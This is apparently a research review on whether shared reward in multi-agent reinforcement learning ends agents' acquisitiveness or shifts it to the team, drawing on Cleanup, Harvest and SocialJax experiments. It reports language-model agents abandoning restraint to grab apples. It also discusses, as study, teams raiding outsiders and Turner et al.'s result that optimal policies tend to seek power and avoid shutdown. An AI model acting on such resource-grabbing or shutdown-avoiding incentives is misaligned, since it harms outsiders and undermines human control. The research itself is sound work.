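# Does shared reward remove acquisitiveness from cooperating AI agents, or move it to the team?

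## What the question asks, and the terms it needs

With shared reward, or team reward, each AI agent in a group receives the sum or average of what the whole group earns, instead of its own earnings alone. Researchers use it to train agents to cooperate, and agents trained this way often stop taking things from one another. That alone does not show that they have become less acquisitive. The group may also take less from its surroundings and from agents outside it, or its members may now take as a group instead of individually.

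An invented case shows how shared reward could move acquisitiveness to the team instead of removing it. Five agents pick apples in an orchard in a simple computer game. Each apple earns a point, and training gives every agent the average of the five scores. After enough rounds, they stop driving each other off the trees, pick slowly enough for the apples to grow back, and share the crop evenly. Two other agents pick a second orchard next door, and their scores don't count toward the average. The five cross over and take every apple, and nothing grows there again. Anyone who watched only how the five treat each other would conclude that training had removed their greed, even though the two neighbours have lost their whole harvest.

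The question matters in practice because developers now run language-model collectives, groups of AI agents that communicate and divide work on a common task. But the terms and much of the experimental work come from small games.

### Reward, policy and return

In reinforcement learning, a program called the agent improves by trial and error. At each time step, the agent receives an observation, takes an action and receives a number called the reward. Its policy is the rule that turns observations into actions, usually by giving each possible action a probability. The return is the total reward over an episode, or one full play of the game.

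Training changes the policy so as to raise the expected return, and it normally discounts rewards that lie further off. Du, Leibo and colleagues (2023), in *A Review of Cooperation in Multi-Agent Learning*, give the standard form of the goal, the expected value of

*r*₀ + γ*r*₁ + γ²*r*₂ + …

where *r*₀ is the reward now, *r*₁ the reward one step later, and γ (the discount factor) a number between 0 and 1. With γ = 0.99, an apple 20 steps away counts for 0.82 of an apple now, and an apple 200 steps away for 0.13.

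The agents' policies together form a joint policy, and the sum of their returns is the collective return. Du and colleagues classify multi-agent settings by their rewards. In a cooperative setting, all agents have one common reward. In a competitive setting, one agent's gain is another's loss. In a mixed-motive setting, each agent has its own reward and has reasons both to help and to hinder the others. Two teams that compete while their members cooperate also count as mixed-motive, so shared reward makes a setting cooperative only among the agents that share it.

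### Cleanup and Harvest

Two grid-world games recur in this research. *Inequity aversion improves cooperation in intertemporal social dilemmas* (Hughes, Leibo and colleagues, 2018) sets out rules for five agents, each of which sees only the part of the map around it. In both games, an apple gives a reward of 1. Every agent also has a fining beam, which takes 1 point from the agent that fires it and 50 from the agent it hits.

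In Harvest, apples regrow only near other apples. An empty spot with three or more apples nearby has a 5% chance of growing a new one at each step, so the average wait is 20 steps. The chance falls to 2% with two apples nearby and to 0.5% with one, which makes the average wait 200 steps. A patch that loses its last apple stays bare for the rest of the 1,000-step episode.

An agent that trains on its own reward still has good reason to eat that last apple. Willis, Du and colleagues (2025) explain in *Quantifying the Self-Interest Level of Markov Social Dilemmas* that the harvester gets the whole benefit, while everybody shares the loss from slower regrowth. Discounting strengthens the incentive because the lost apples lie in the future. In their experiments, all five training runs kept the orchard productive with two to four agents, but the harvest collapsed with five to seven because each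 agent's own share of the damage was too small to deter it from overharvesting.

Agents fail differently in Cleanup, where apples grow in a field but depend on a river elsewhere on the map. As waste builds up in the river, the apples grow more slowly, and once it covers 40% of the river they stop growing. Each episode starts just past that point, so somebody has to clean before anyone can eat. Cleaning earns no reward, and an agent that waits in the field can eat the apples that the cleaners made possible, but if every agent waits, nobody eats. Selfish agents sometimes do some of the cleaning. In a run that Willis and colleagues recorded, three of seven agents cleaned at the start, left for the field as soon as apples appeared, and went back to cleaning only when the apples ran out.

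Guo, Shi and colleagues (2025) measured the effect of changing only the reward in *SocialJax*, a faster implementation of these games. With individual rewards, their agents reached a mean return of 67 in the open version of Harvest and 0 in Cleanup. With a common reward, the same learning algorithm reached 420 in Harvest and 970 in Cleanup.

Both games are social dilemmas, meaning that each agent gains by a choice that leaves all of them worse off if they all make it. In Cleanup, an agent gains by free-riding once enough others are cleaning, a temptation that researchers in this field call greed. In open Harvest, the SocialJax experiments found fear instead, meaning that an agent does better to grab when others are grabbing, but better to hold back when all the others hold back. Willis and colleagues, however, found that an agent in Harvest does better by grabbing, no matter what the others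 do. The two groups used different maps and trained agents, which may explain the disagreement.

### The reward-sharing formula

Sharing can be partial. Write *r*ᵢ for what agent *i* earns by itself and *r̄* for the average over its team. The reward that agent *i* trains on is then

*r*ᵢ′ = (1 − *w*) *r*ᵢ + *w* *r̄*

where *w* runs from 0 to 1. Take a team of five in which one agent eats an apple worth 1.

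- At *w* = 0 the eater gets 1 and its teammates get nothing. Each agent trains on its own earnings.
- At *w* = 0.5 the eater gets 0.6 (half the apple, plus half of a one-fifth share) and each teammate gets 0.1.
- At *w* = 1 all five get 0.2, whoever ate the apple. This is full team reward. Paying the sum instead of the average multiplies every reward by five and leaves the best policy the same.

The formula shows why sharing rewards can help agents succeed in Cleanup. A cleaner who never visits the field earns nothing at *w* = 0, but at *w* = 1 it earns as much from each apple as the agent that eats it. Willis and colleagues found that after training with shared rewards, one agent became a full-time cleaner and harvested no apples.

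Berner, Brockman and colleagues (2019), in *Dota 2 with Large Scale Deep Reinforcement Learning*, call *w* "team spirit". They raised it from 0.3 to 1.0 while training OpenAI Five, a system that plays a video game between two teams of five heroes. Willis and colleagues call the rule reward exchange, and use *s* for the fraction of its own reward that an agent ends up keeping. For a team of *n* agents, the two versions agree when *s* = 1 − *w* + *w*/*n*, so full team reward means *s* = 1/*n*. Willis and colleagues started with seven agents already trained to be selfish and increased the sharing step by step. The agents in Harvest reached full cooperation at a *w* of about 0.8, and those in Cleanup needed slightly more. Agents that had not first learned selfish policies in a group needed somewhat less sharing but learned more slowly.

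Full sharing also makes learning harder. When all agents receive the same reward, none can easily tell whose action earned it (the credit assignment problem), and an idle agent collects as much as a busy one. Berner and colleagues therefore began with a low team spirit, so that each hero first got a clear signal about its own skill. In the SocialJax version of Cleanup, agents did best when a teammate's apple counted half as much as their own, with a mean return of 1,780 against 970 under full sharing. So a poor result at *w* = 1 may reflect a failure of learning rather than what the reward favours.

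Other adjustments also make an agent's reward depend on the rewards of other agents. Inequity aversion, which Hughes and colleagues tested, penalises an agent for having less or more than the others. Social value orientation, the subject of *Social diversity and social preferences in mixed-motive reinforcement learning* (2020), sets how an agent weighs its own reward against theirs.

The formula does not specify who belongs to the team. In most runs of Cleanup and Harvest, the average covers every agent in the game. *Exploring the Benefits of Teams in Multiagent Learning* (Radke, Larson and Brecht, 2022) instead splits the population into separate teams. In its version of Cleanup, six agents can form two teams of three, and each agent receives the average reward of its own team. The three agents on the other team are outsiders, which here means agents or people whose gains and losses do not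 enter the team's reward.

### Shared reward, shared weights, shared information

Shared reward often comes with two other kinds of sharing, and their effects are easy to confuse. Agents share weights when they run copies of the same neural network, with the same internal parameters. They share information when they see each other's observations or exchange messages. They may also share information only during training, through a common critic, which is a network that takes all their observations as input and estimates how well things are going.

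OpenAI Five had all three. Identical copies of one network controlled the five heroes, received nearly the same observations and, late in training, split their rewards equally. Its teamwork is therefore weak evidence about the effect of reward sharing alone.

Other experiments separate the three. Willis and colleagues gave agents a team reward but separate networks, and the agents learned to cooperate. Some of the main SocialJax training runs did the reverse, using one network to control every agent but training each agent on its own reward. These runs mostly produced selfish behaviour and low returns.

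The same thing happens with current language models. In *OpenSocialJax*, Guo, Fang and colleagues (2026) put five copies of one model into extended versions of the two games and repeated this for eight models. The agents could not send messages, and each saw only its own score. With nearly every model, fewer and fewer agents did the work in Cleanup over repeated trials. In Harvest, every team exhausted the orchard within each trial. Claude Opus 5.5, the strongest model in both games, made the apples last much longer than the other models did, until most of its copies concluded that restraint was not worthwhile. One wrote, "Saving apples for regrowth rarely pays; eat the good ones before rivals do", although its rivals were copies of itself. Agents with the same weights still have separate interests when they are scored separately.

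### Three measurements of acquisitiveness

Acquisitiveness here means a learned tendency to gain or hold more resources than the task needs, or to take them at others' expense. A single score would hide the problem in the opening case, so acquisitiveness needs three measurements.

The first thing to measure is what members take from each other. In the game Coins, also part of SocialJax, two agents collect coins of two colours, and an agent loses points when its partner picks up a coin of its colour. The number of coins picked up this way measures taking directly. Equality of income is a poorer measure. The full-time cleaner ate no apples, even though nobody had taken any from it, and at *w* = 1 every member's training reward is equal by construction, even if one agent eats the whole crop.

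To measure what the group takes from the environment, Guo and colleagues count the apples left on the map in Harvest, and Hughes and colleagues use the average time at which agents collect their rewards, which is early if the orchard dies early. Neither measure can be interpreted alone. Some agents trained to be altruistic left apples unpicked so that others could have them, and the return fell while the map stayed full. "More than the task needs" is also hard to define in a game where every apple earns a point. The workable definition of excess is picking apples faster than they can grow back.

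The remaining measurement is how much the group takes from outsiders, measured by how much worse off the outsiders are than they would have been alongside the same agents trained on individual rewards. It doesn't apply to games where everyone is on one team. Dota 2 has opponents, but Berner and colleagues subtracted the opponents' average reward from each hero's own. The agents were therefore rewarded for hurting the other side, so their aggression isn't evidence of what shared reward does to agents without that incentive.

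The table gives invented numbers for one team over one episode. The first column shows how many apples members lost to teammates. The second shows how many apples were picked beyond what regrew, on ground that no outsider uses. The third shows how many apples outsiders lost to the team.

| Training and outcome | From teammates | From the environment | From outsiders |
|---|---|---|---|
| Individual reward | 40 | 100 | 30 |
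| Shared reward, less taking everywhere | 0 | 50 | 10 |
| Shared reward, change only inside the team | 0 | 100 | 30 |
| Shared reward, more taking outside the team | 0 | 140 | 80 |
| Shared reward, the two orchards of the opening case | 0 | 0 | 90 |

The first column is zero in every row with shared reward, so an experiment that measures only what happens inside the team cannot distinguish these outcomes.

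There are three views on what shared reward does to acquisitiveness. The first is that it removes acquisitiveness, because agents that no longer gain by outdoing each other have less reason to take in general. The second is that it moves acquisitiveness to the team, which then pursues its common return at the expense of the environment and outsiders, as a selfish agent would. The third is that the effect depends on how agents win resources, so shared reward reduces taking where restraint and upkeep bring in the most, and increases it where seizing resources and excluding others bring in more.

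## The case that shared reward removes acquisitiveness

The case starts from the claim that agents grab resources because other agents may take them first. An agent that leaves an apple on the tree can't count on finding it there later. Under shared reward, an apple counts the same whichever agent eats it, so the agent loses nothing by waiting. Much of what looks like greed in multi-agent training would then be a response to rivals, and should disappear when agents share reward.

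### Why agents race for an apple

Suppose five agents share an orchard and divide later harvests equally. Picking a particular apple earns 1 point now, but the patch then grows back more slowly and the group loses 3 apples later, or 0.6 of an apple per agent. The table shows what one agent gains or loses compared with nobody picking the apple.

| Who picks the apple | Agent trains on its own reward | Agent trains on the average of all five |
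|---|---|---|
| The agent itself | +0.4 | −0.4 |
| One of the other four | −0.6 | −0.4 |
| Nobody | 0 | 0 |

An agent that trains on its own reward gains by picking the apple even if the others would have left it. If another agent would have picked it, the first has more reason to hurry, because it gets a full point more by picking the apple itself. When agents train on the team average, it makes no difference who picks, and all five do best if nobody does. Under partial sharing, the advantage of picking first shrinks to 1 − *w*, where *w* is the degree of sharing. In this example, an agent no longer gains by picking once *w* reaches 0.5.

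Full sharing therefore leaves a team with the same problem as a lone harvester, who has good reason to be careful. In *A multi-agent reinforcement learning model of common-pool resource appropriation*, Perolat, Beattie and colleagues (2017) trained agents on their own rewards in a game much like Harvest. A single agent on a small map learned to pick apples at close to the best sustainable rate. Groups of agents did well only at the start of training, while still moving at random. As they got better at finding apples, they began to strip the orchard about halfway through each episode, and at the low point they collected less than half as many apples as when they moved randomly.

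The harvest later recovered because the agents learned to use a beam that removes another agent from the game for 25 steps. With fewer agents picking at any moment, the trees could grow back. Perolat and colleagues then gave the beam to only one agent out of twelve. That agent took over a territory, kept the others out and collected more than they did. It harvested sustainably inside the territory, where no other agent could reach the apples, but it had gained that security by excluding the others. On the view set out here, shared reward gives everyone in the group the same security without excluding anyone.

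These experiments don't separate the effect of rivalry from the effect of numbers, because a lone agent also picks fewer apples than a crowd can. To separate them, an experiment has to keep the number of agents fixed and change only the reward they train on.

### Penalties for unequal rewards

The experiments that made this approach well known did not pool rewards. Hughes and colleagues wanted to know how cooperation could arise among agents that each have their own motives, and a team reward would have assumed the answer. They also had practical objections to it. The credit assignment problem gets worse as a group grows, and agents trained on a group reward fit themselves too closely to their particular partners. Instead, they gave each agent a penalty for inequality, taken from a 1999 model of human fairness by the economists Ernst Fehr and Klaus Schmidt. For agent *i* in a group of *N*,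 with each sum running over the other agents *j*, the adjusted reward is

*U*ᵢ = *r*ᵢ − α/(*N* − 1) · Σ max(*r*ⱼ − *r*ᵢ, 0) − β/(*N* − 1) · Σ max(*r*ᵢ − *r*ⱼ, 0)

The α term lowers an agent's reward when others have more than it does (disadvantageous inequity), and the β term lowers it when the agent has more than others (advantageous inequity). Hughes and colleagues compare the two to envy and guilt. Their strongest results came at α = 5 and β = 0.05. At those values, if one agent in a group of five earns 6 and the other four earn 1 each, the rich agent ends up with 5.75 and each poor agent with −5.25.

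The formula needs a change before it fits a game that runs over time. Agents eat at different moments, so a comparison made at a single step would make whoever had just bitten into an apple look rich. The agents therefore compare smoothed rewards, which follow the rule

*e*ᵢ(*t*) = γλ · *e*ᵢ(*t* − 1) + *r*ᵢ(*t*)

where γ is the discount factor and λ sets how quickly past rewards fade. Each agent can see the smoothed rewards of all the others. At every step it receives its actual reward for that step, minus the penalties worked out from the smoothed values.

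Smoothing also explains how a β as small as 0.05 can matter. If past rewards fade by 2.5% a step, the penalty for a lead of one apple is only 0.05 at first, but it recurs at each step until the lead has faded. If nobody else eats in the meantime, the penalties add up to about 2 points, more than the apple was worth.

Hughes and colleagues trained agents in groups of five. Ordinary agents, each learning from its own reward, failed to cooperate in either Cleanup or Harvest. In Cleanup, groups with the advantageous penalty settled into having two agents keep cleaning, and their collective return rose a great deal. The disadvantageous penalty did not help. In Harvest, the advantageous penalty helped a little. The disadvantageous penalty helped much more, and it worked even when only one of the five agents had it.

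The explanation is that, in Cleanup, an agent that is ahead can reduce its penalty fastest by cleaning the river, which makes apples grow for the others to eat. An agent that is behind cannot reduce its penalty this way. It can fine the agents that are ahead, but that does not make cleaning any more attractive.

In Harvest, agents help the group by holding back from picking apples. The advantageous penalty is a poor guide to when they should hold back, because it changes with which agents happen to be near apples. The disadvantageous penalty works through punishment. An agent that has fallen behind can fine one that is picking fast, which closes the gap and teaches the fast picker to slow down. The orchard survives, but the group loses much of its harvest to fines.

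A short calculation from the paper's supplement adds a reason that concerns how training begins. Suppose that, in the short run, a free-rider earns *d* and a cooperator earns a smaller amount *c*. In a large group where a fraction *f* cooperates, the free-rider is ahead of the group average by *f*(*d* − *c*). If each point of that lead costs it *g* points, free-riding brings in

*d* − *g* · *f*(*d* − *c*)

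and this falls below *c* once *f* is larger than 1/*g*. The advantageous penalty therefore sustains cooperation only where enough agents already cooperate. Hughes and colleagues argue that early training in Cleanup throws up several cooperators and early training in Harvest does not. The same condition explains a weakness that they acknowledge: a few guilty agents among selfish ones are easy to exploit.

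When they delayed the penalty, its benefit disappeared, both for the advantageous form in Cleanup and for the disadvantageous form in Harvest. Selfish acts in these games bring immediate reward and do their damage later, and a learning agent has trouble connecting a bare orchard with something it did hundreds of steps earlier. A prompt penalty substitutes for that distant loss, but the agent associates a late one with whatever it is doing when the penalty arrives.

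That result complicates the case a little, because it suggests that the grabbing came partly from short-sightedness, which a well-timed signal corrects, and not only from rivalry. The two penalties also differ in how well they support the case. In a side experiment, Hughes and colleagues put two agents in separate rooms and gave one of them all the apples, or twice as many as the other. Agents with the advantageous penalty gave apples away, even when that meant losing their own. Agents with the disadvantageous penalty pressed a button that removed a richer neighbour's uneaten apples, although they gained nothing by it. The first kind of agent fits the claim that acquisitiveness has gone, but the second keeps an orchard alive by punishing greed in others, and it will destroy what others have in order to catch up. Neither penalty responds to gains that the whole group shares equally.

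### Agents that aim for a division of rewards

Kevin McKee and colleagues took a different measure from social psychology for *Social diversity and social preferences in mixed-motive reinforcement learning*. Social value orientation describes the split between an agent's own reward and the average reward of the others as an angle:

θ = arctan(average reward of the others / own reward)

An angle of 0° means that the agent gets everything, 45° means an even split, and 90° means that everything goes to the others. Each agent has a target angle θ*, and trains on

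*U*ᵢ = *r*ᵢ − *k* · |θ* − θ|

where *k* sets how much a miss costs. The weight that worked best was 0.2 in HarvestPatch, a version of Harvest with separate clusters of trees, and 0.1 in Cleanup.

For each game, McKee and colleagues trained 12 uniform populations of 30 agents, in which all members shared a target of 0°, 45° or 90°. They also trained 80 mixed populations, whose targets varied around averages between 15° and 75°. Five agents from a population played in each episode. In the table, an equality of 1 means all agents earned the same, and 0 means one agent earned everything.

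| Population | HarvestPatch return | HarvestPatch equality | Cleanup return | Cleanup equality |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Uniform, 0° | 588 | 0.90 | −10 | 0.16 |
| Uniform, 45° | 666 | 0.97 | 1 | 0.54 |
| Uniform, 90° | 1,553 | 0.29 | 564 | 0.41 |
| Mixed, average 75° | 1,168 | 0.76 | 1,939 | 0.87 |

The low equality of the 90° populations was surprising. Even when every agent wants the reward to go to others, some agents have to collect the apples. Most agents in these populations stopped harvesting for themselves and supported the group, while a few specialised in collecting the apples this support made available. McKee and colleagues treat this as a version of the lazy agent problem, because the helpers neglect their own task and never learn a policy that would serve them in a different group. The typical agent did better in the mixed populations than in the uniform ones, with a median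 return of 27.8 against 15.8 in HarvestPatch and 14.4 against 4.2 in Cleanup.

It is less clear that variety itself made the difference. The best mixed population was at 75°, where there was no uniform population to compare it with. At 45°, where both kinds exist, the results differ little in HarvestPatch (666 against 764) and are close to zero for both in Cleanup.

The behaviour of individual agents is more informative about acquisitiveness. McKee and colleagues followed one mixed population in each game for 100 episodes. In HarvestPatch, agents whose targets gave more weight to others' rewards were more likely to spare the last apple in a cluster. They also kept further away from other agents, which spread the picking over more trees. In Cleanup, agents with higher targets removed more waste and set off for the river while apples were still in view. The more the others' rewards mattered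 to these agents, the less they took and the more carefully they took it. However, they were somewhat more selfish than their targets.

### Letting selection choose the reward

In both of these studies, a researcher wrote the social motive by hand. In *Evolving intrinsic motivations for altruistic behavior*, Wang, Hughes and colleagues (2018) asked whether such a motive would emerge on its own. They split each agent into two neural networks. A policy network chose the actions and learned within episodes. A very small reward network, with two hidden units, took in how much each agent in the group had recently earned and produced an extra reward, which was added to the reward from apples. Over a longer timescale, they copied the successful networks of both kinds, making small random changes to the reward networks.

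The result depended on whether the reward networks were selected for individual or group return. When each agent had its own reward network and selection favoured high individual returns, the reward networks evolved to be selfish. Randomly formed groups of these agents earned nothing in Cleanup, the same as agents with no reward network, and only moderately more than such agents in Harvest. In the other arrangement, all five players in an episode used the same reward network, which was selected for the whole group's return, while the policy networks were still selected for individual return. These groups did about as well as those with the hand-written inequity penalties.

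Matching cooperative agents with each other also worked, provided the agents had reward networks. But the matching requires a reliable sign of which agents are cooperative, and Wang and colleagues point out that agents in such games don't normally have one.

The evolved reward networks differed between the two games. In Cleanup, agents only needed to find other agents' rewards rewarding. In Harvest, the network had two parts with opposing effects, which Wang and colleagues tentatively interpret as a check on overharvesting by others. This indirectly supports the removal view, because selection on the group's success, with no instruction to be fair, produced agents that found it rewarding when another agent got an apple. But the group's return determined which networks survived, so selection did not favour restraint unless it raised that return.

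### Where the comparisons stand now

By 2026 these methods had become standard points of comparison. *Modeling human reputation-seeking behavior in a spatio-temporally complex public good provision game* (2025) describes the advantageous penalty as one of the first ways to make agents cooperate in Cleanup. *Fairness over Equality* (2026) builds on inequity aversion and social value orientation and tries to improve them for groups of unequal agents. *Integrated Altruistic and Fairness Preference Induces Advanced Mutual Cooperation* (2026) compares a newer reward with two baselines, the group-average reward and inequity aversion.

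The most useful recent comparison is SocialJax, in which Guo and colleagues found a higher return under common reward than under individual reward in all nine of its games. They also measured behaviour directly, with a different count for each game.

| Game | What was counted | Individual reward | Common reward |
|---|---|---|---|
| Coins | Coins of the collector's own colour | 101 | 164 |
| Harvest, open | Apples left on the map | 0.9 | 23.7 |
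| Harvest, two rooms with one entrance each | Apples left on the map | 1.7 | 17.6 |
| Harvest, two rooms with two entrances each | Apples left on the map | 1.4 | 17.8 |
| Cleanup | River tiles cleaned | 9 | 110 |
| Coop Mining | Gold, which takes several agents to mine | 298 | 522 |
| Mushrooms | Blue mushrooms, which feed only the other agents | 4 | 20 |
| Gift Refinement | Tokens received from other agents | 0.03 | 28 |
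| Prisoner's Dilemma | Cooperative resources collected | 59 | 74 |

In Coins, an agent that takes a coin of its partner's colour gains 1 point and the partner loses 2, so the joint return falls by 1. Under common reward, the agents collected 164 coins of their own colours and had a joint return of 164, so they can have taken almost none of each other's. Under individual reward, they collected 101 coins of their own colours and had a joint return of 39. If these figures come from comparable runs, the agents took roughly 60 coins from each other per episode.

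The Harvest results isolate the effect of reward, which the lone-harvester experiment did not, because all seven agents stayed in the orchard and only the reward changed. On the open map, they left about one apple standing with individual reward and about 24 with common reward. They also collected far more apples with common reward, so the fuller trees were not due to a failure to harvest. This is the best evidence in these games that shared reward reduces taking from the environment as well as from teammates.

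Guo and colleagues also mixed agents trained on common reward with agents trained on individual reward. In open Harvest, a single selfish agent severely reduced the others' returns, typically by eating the last apple in a patch. The agents trained on common reward mostly kept holding back anyway. If their restraint had depended on who shared the proceeds, one might expect them to drop it around a selfish agent. It looks more like a habit that persisted when the reward was no longer shared by everyone, as one would expect if training had removed acquisitiveness. This evidence is limited because these agents had never trained alongside an outsider and had no opportunity to learn to treat one differently.

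The amount of sharing needed varies by game. In Coop Mining, agents came close to their best performance when a teammate's reward counted a quarter as much as their own. Open Harvest and Gift Refinement needed full sharing. Social value orientation shows a similar threshold. In SocialJax's open Harvest, a target of 45° produced a return of 68, no better than selfishness, while 67.5° produced 238. This matches McKee's earlier finding of the same weakness at 45° in uniform populations. Agents with a weak regard for others may therefore keep competing for apples as before.

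Inequity aversion has proved more fragile. *Self-Referenced Social Preferences* (2026) studies agents that cannot observe each other's rewards and must estimate them. When those agents also saw only part of the map, one version of inequity aversion earned nothing in Cleanup. With memory, the agents earned about 400 apples there, and in Harvest they did no better than selfish learners. They misjudged how well the others were doing, so they reacted to gaps that did not exist. The penalties in the 2018 experiments relied on exact information about everyone's rewards, which few real groups would have.

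The same comparison shows that a productive group can still be very unequal. Agents trained with one of its social-preference rewards collected about 1,900 apples in Cleanup, but the poorest agent got none because the group had split into eaters and cleaners. Agents trained with another collected about 1,280, and none of them was left with nothing. When the agents had memory, the totals rose to 2,196 and 1,725, but the first group's poorest agent still got none. A cleaner in such a group is poor, but its teammates haven't taken anything from it, as with the full-time cleaner that Willis and colleagues observed.

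Mixing individual and collective reward can also protect a shared resource. In *Learning Incentive Structures for Cooperative Resilience in Multi-Agent Systems under Social Dilemmas*, Chacon-Chamorro, Giraldo and Quijano (2026) put two agents around one tree that holds 16 apples. Each agent's reward combined its own consumption with a shared term learned from 500 episodes of random play, ranked by how well the group coped with a disruption. These agents ate the last apple in 13.2% of episodes, far less often than agents trained on consumption alone, and they ate more in total. In a larger version with four agents and three trees, they ate the last apple in 6 of 50 episodes, compared with 25 of 50 for agents trained on consumption alone.

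This supports the view less than it first appears to. The shared term was built from features such as the number of apples left and how densely they grew around each agent, not from the other agent's apples, so it could directly encourage the agents to keep the tree full. Sharing the term may have contributed little to their restraint.

Most of the evidence from language models so far concerns agents scored separately rather than together. In OpenSocialJax, where each model saw only its own apples, the notes agents wrote between trials help to explain why so many stopped cleaning. One agent decided to rely on the others' cleaning and concentrate on harvesting. Guo and colleagues suggest that such agents credited their good scores to their own picking and overlooked the cleaning that had made the apples grow. This fits the claim that separate scoring sustains free-riding, but it can't show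 whether a shared score would have ended it.

Willis and colleagues see a use for reward exchange outside games. They argue that fishing quotas often fail because each boat still gains by overfishing, and that having boats share part of the value of their catch would weaken that incentive. The proposal applies the removal view to a practical problem, but it also shows the view's limit, since a fleet that shares its catch has no more reason than before to leave fish for a fleet outside the scheme.

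The experiments have the same limit. Whenever agents trained on shared or compared rewards, the sharing or comparison included every agent in the game. SocialJax introduced selfish strangers only after training had finished. The results therefore support the claim that such rewards reduce taking from teammates and, in Harvest, from the orchard that the teammates depend on. Finding out how agents behave when they learn alongside others whose losses don't lower their own reward would require experiments with more than one team.

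## The case that acquisitiveness moves to the team

This view rests on a different interpretation of the last section's results. Agents on a common reward do stop taking from each other, and in Harvest they spare the trees they depend on. But the lone harvester that Perolat and colleagues trained also picked carefully, even though it had no one else to consider. On this view, shared reward turns a group into a larger version of that harvester. Its members have no reason to take from each other, just as a person gains nothing by moving money from one pocket to another, but the team has as much reason to take from outsiders as a selfish agent did.

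Agents that share a single payoff and communicate well amount to one decision-maker with many bodies. A decision-maker that maximises reward usually has reason to gather resources, so the team usually does too. The team's reward also does not account for what outsiders lose.

### One payoff, many bodies

The first step of this argument comes from *Economic Theory of Teams* (1972), in which the economists Jacob Marschak and Roy Radner define a team as a group whose members all want the same outcome but know different things and control different actions. Because the members have no conflicts of interest, they only have to work out who should know what and who should do what.

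Craig Boutilier, a computer scientist, brought the idea into reinforcement learning in 1996. He started from the Markov decision process, the standard model of a single agent, which consists of a set of states, a set of actions, a rule that gives the chance of each next state, and a reward. In his multi-agent version, several agents act at once, the next state depends on their combined actions, and they all receive the same reward.

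When every agent trains on the team average, they all maximise the same expected return, so any policy change that helps one helps the others equally. The best joint policy is the one a central planner would choose if it controlled all the agents. With five agents and eight actions each, the planner would choose from 8⁵ = 32,768 joint actions at each step, but would otherwise face an ordinary single-agent problem.

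The equivalence holds for the best joint policy, but agents that choose separately can fail to reach that policy. Suppose two agents each go left or right, and both earn a point if they match. Matching on left is as good as matching on right, but if each agent flips its own coin, they match only half the time. A convention or a message solves the problem, which is why the argument assumes good communication.

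### The race for apples returns between teams

In the last section's example, picking an apple earns 1 point now and reduces the orchard's later harvests by 3 apples. Now suppose twenty agents divide the later harvests equally and share reward in teams of different sizes. The table shows each team's total gain or loss compared with nobody picking the apple.

| How the twenty agents share reward | Team that picks the apple | Each other team |
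|---|---|---|
| One team of twenty | −2 | none |
| Two teams of ten | −0.5 | −1.5 |
| Four teams of five | +0.25 | −0.75 |
| No sharing | +0.85 | −0.15 |

The four teams of five behave like selfish individuals, because each gains by picking no matter what the others do. The two teams of ten would both rather leave the apple, but each does better to pick it if the other is about to pick it. Only the single team of twenty has no reason to hurry. Sharing reward therefore ends the race within a team, but teams can keep racing each other until everyone who uses the orchard is on the same team.

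When outsiders have an orchard to themselves, as in the opening case, the team bears none of the later loss, so every apple it takes there is a net gain of 1.

A selfish agent would also gain by raiding that orchard, so sharing reward doesn't create the incentive, but it may make the raid easier. Members that no longer compete with each other can spend that time on a shared goal, and some actions, like mining gold in Coop Mining, need several agents. A team could then take more from its neighbours than its members would have taken separately.

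### Why fairness penalties don't restrain a team

Inequity aversion offers no protection against an acquisitive team if only the team's members are compared, because its two penalties depend only on differences between the agents in the comparison. If five members each gain 10, every difference is zero, so both penalties are zero and each agent's adjusted reward is 10. If they each gain 100, the penalties are still zero and the adjusted reward is 100, whether the extra 90 came from better harvesting or was taken from the neighbours.

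The penalties can even push a reluctant member to join a raid. Suppose four members raid the neighbours and earn 100 each, while the fifth stays home and earns 10. With the settings that Hughes and colleagues used for their strongest results (α = 5 for having less, β = 0.05 for having more), the raiders get 98.9 each after penalties. The one that stayed home gets 10 − 5 × 90 = −440. It can reduce its penalty by fining the raiders, as agents did in Harvest, or by joining them.

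A member that raids the neighbours alone receives a small penalty for having more apples than its teammates. It can avoid the penalty by sharing the apples with them, without giving any back to the neighbours.

Social value orientation also doesn't measure how much the group earns in total. If every agent in an equal group earns ten times as much, the ratio between each agent's reward and the others' average stays at 1, and the angle stays at 45°. Such a rise would not have increased the penalty that McKee and colleagues' agents received for missing their target angles.

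These results follow from the formulas alone. They show only that the penalties themselves do not restrain agents, who might still hold back for other reasons.

### A theorem about options and power

The reward so far has been apples, which gives the agents an obvious reason to gather resources. Many AI systems are rewarded for something else, such as a correct proof or a working program. The argument applies to them only if they have an instrumental incentive, meaning that resources help with whatever task they are given. *Will artificial agents pursue power by default?* (2025) counts resources, along with information and cognitive enhancement, among the things that increase an agent's power to achieve its goals.

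The best-known formal result comes from Turner, Smith and colleagues (2019), in *Optimal Policies Tend To Seek Power*. They consider a single agent following an optimal policy in a Markov decision process with finitely many states and actions. The agent can see its state, and the reward depends on that state. They keep the environment fixed and examine optimal policies across different reward functions.

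Suppose an agent is at a fork. The left path leads to a single state where it must stay forever, which could represent being switched off. The right path leads to a room where it can settle in any of three states. There are 24 ways to assign rewards of 5, 3, 2 and 1 to these four end states, and 18 of them put the 5 in the room on the right. An agent that maximizes its long-run average reward therefore goes right in 18 of the 24 cases.

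The general theorem compares sets of long-run outcomes instead of single states. A larger set contains a copy of a smaller one if swapping the labels of some pairs of states turns the smaller set into part of the larger one. If it does, and neither set overlaps with the other outcomes worth aiming for, optimal policies tend to end up in the larger set. "Tend to" means that, for any reward function, at least as many ways of shuffling its values among the states favour the larger set as favour the smaller one.

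A switched-off agent can't reach any other state, so policies that maximise average reward tend to avoid shutdown. In Turner and colleagues' Pac-Man example, the best policy under most reward functions keeps the player away from the ghosts, even though most of these functions have little in common with the game's real score.

They also define power as a number. Let *V*ᵒᵖᵗ(*s*) be the most that an agent can earn from state *s* onwards under a given reward function *R*. The power of the state is

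(1 − γ)/γ × average of [*V*ᵒᵖᵗ(*s*) − *R*(*s*)]

where the average runs over reward functions. Subtracting *R*(*s*) leaves out the reward that the agent already has, and the factor in front stops the result from growing without limit as γ approaches 1. If rewards are random numbers between 0 and 1, a state with no way out has a power of 1/2. A state from which the agent can choose between two permanent outcomes has a power of 2/3, the expected value of the better of two draws, and with three outcomes the power is 3/4.

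Seeking more power is not always optimal. In one small environment in the paper's appendix, an action that leads to a power of 3/4 is optimal for only a third of reward functions, while one that leads to a power of 2/3 is optimal for two thirds. Another result in the paper, about keeping options open, holds however much agents discount the future, but it requires symmetries that few environments have.

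The theorem doesn't directly cover taking resources. Turner and colleagues only conjecture that the optimal policies of far-sighted agents tend to accumulate resources to the detriment of other agents. They say they don't yet understand formally when seeking power disempowers others.

### From one agent to a joint policy

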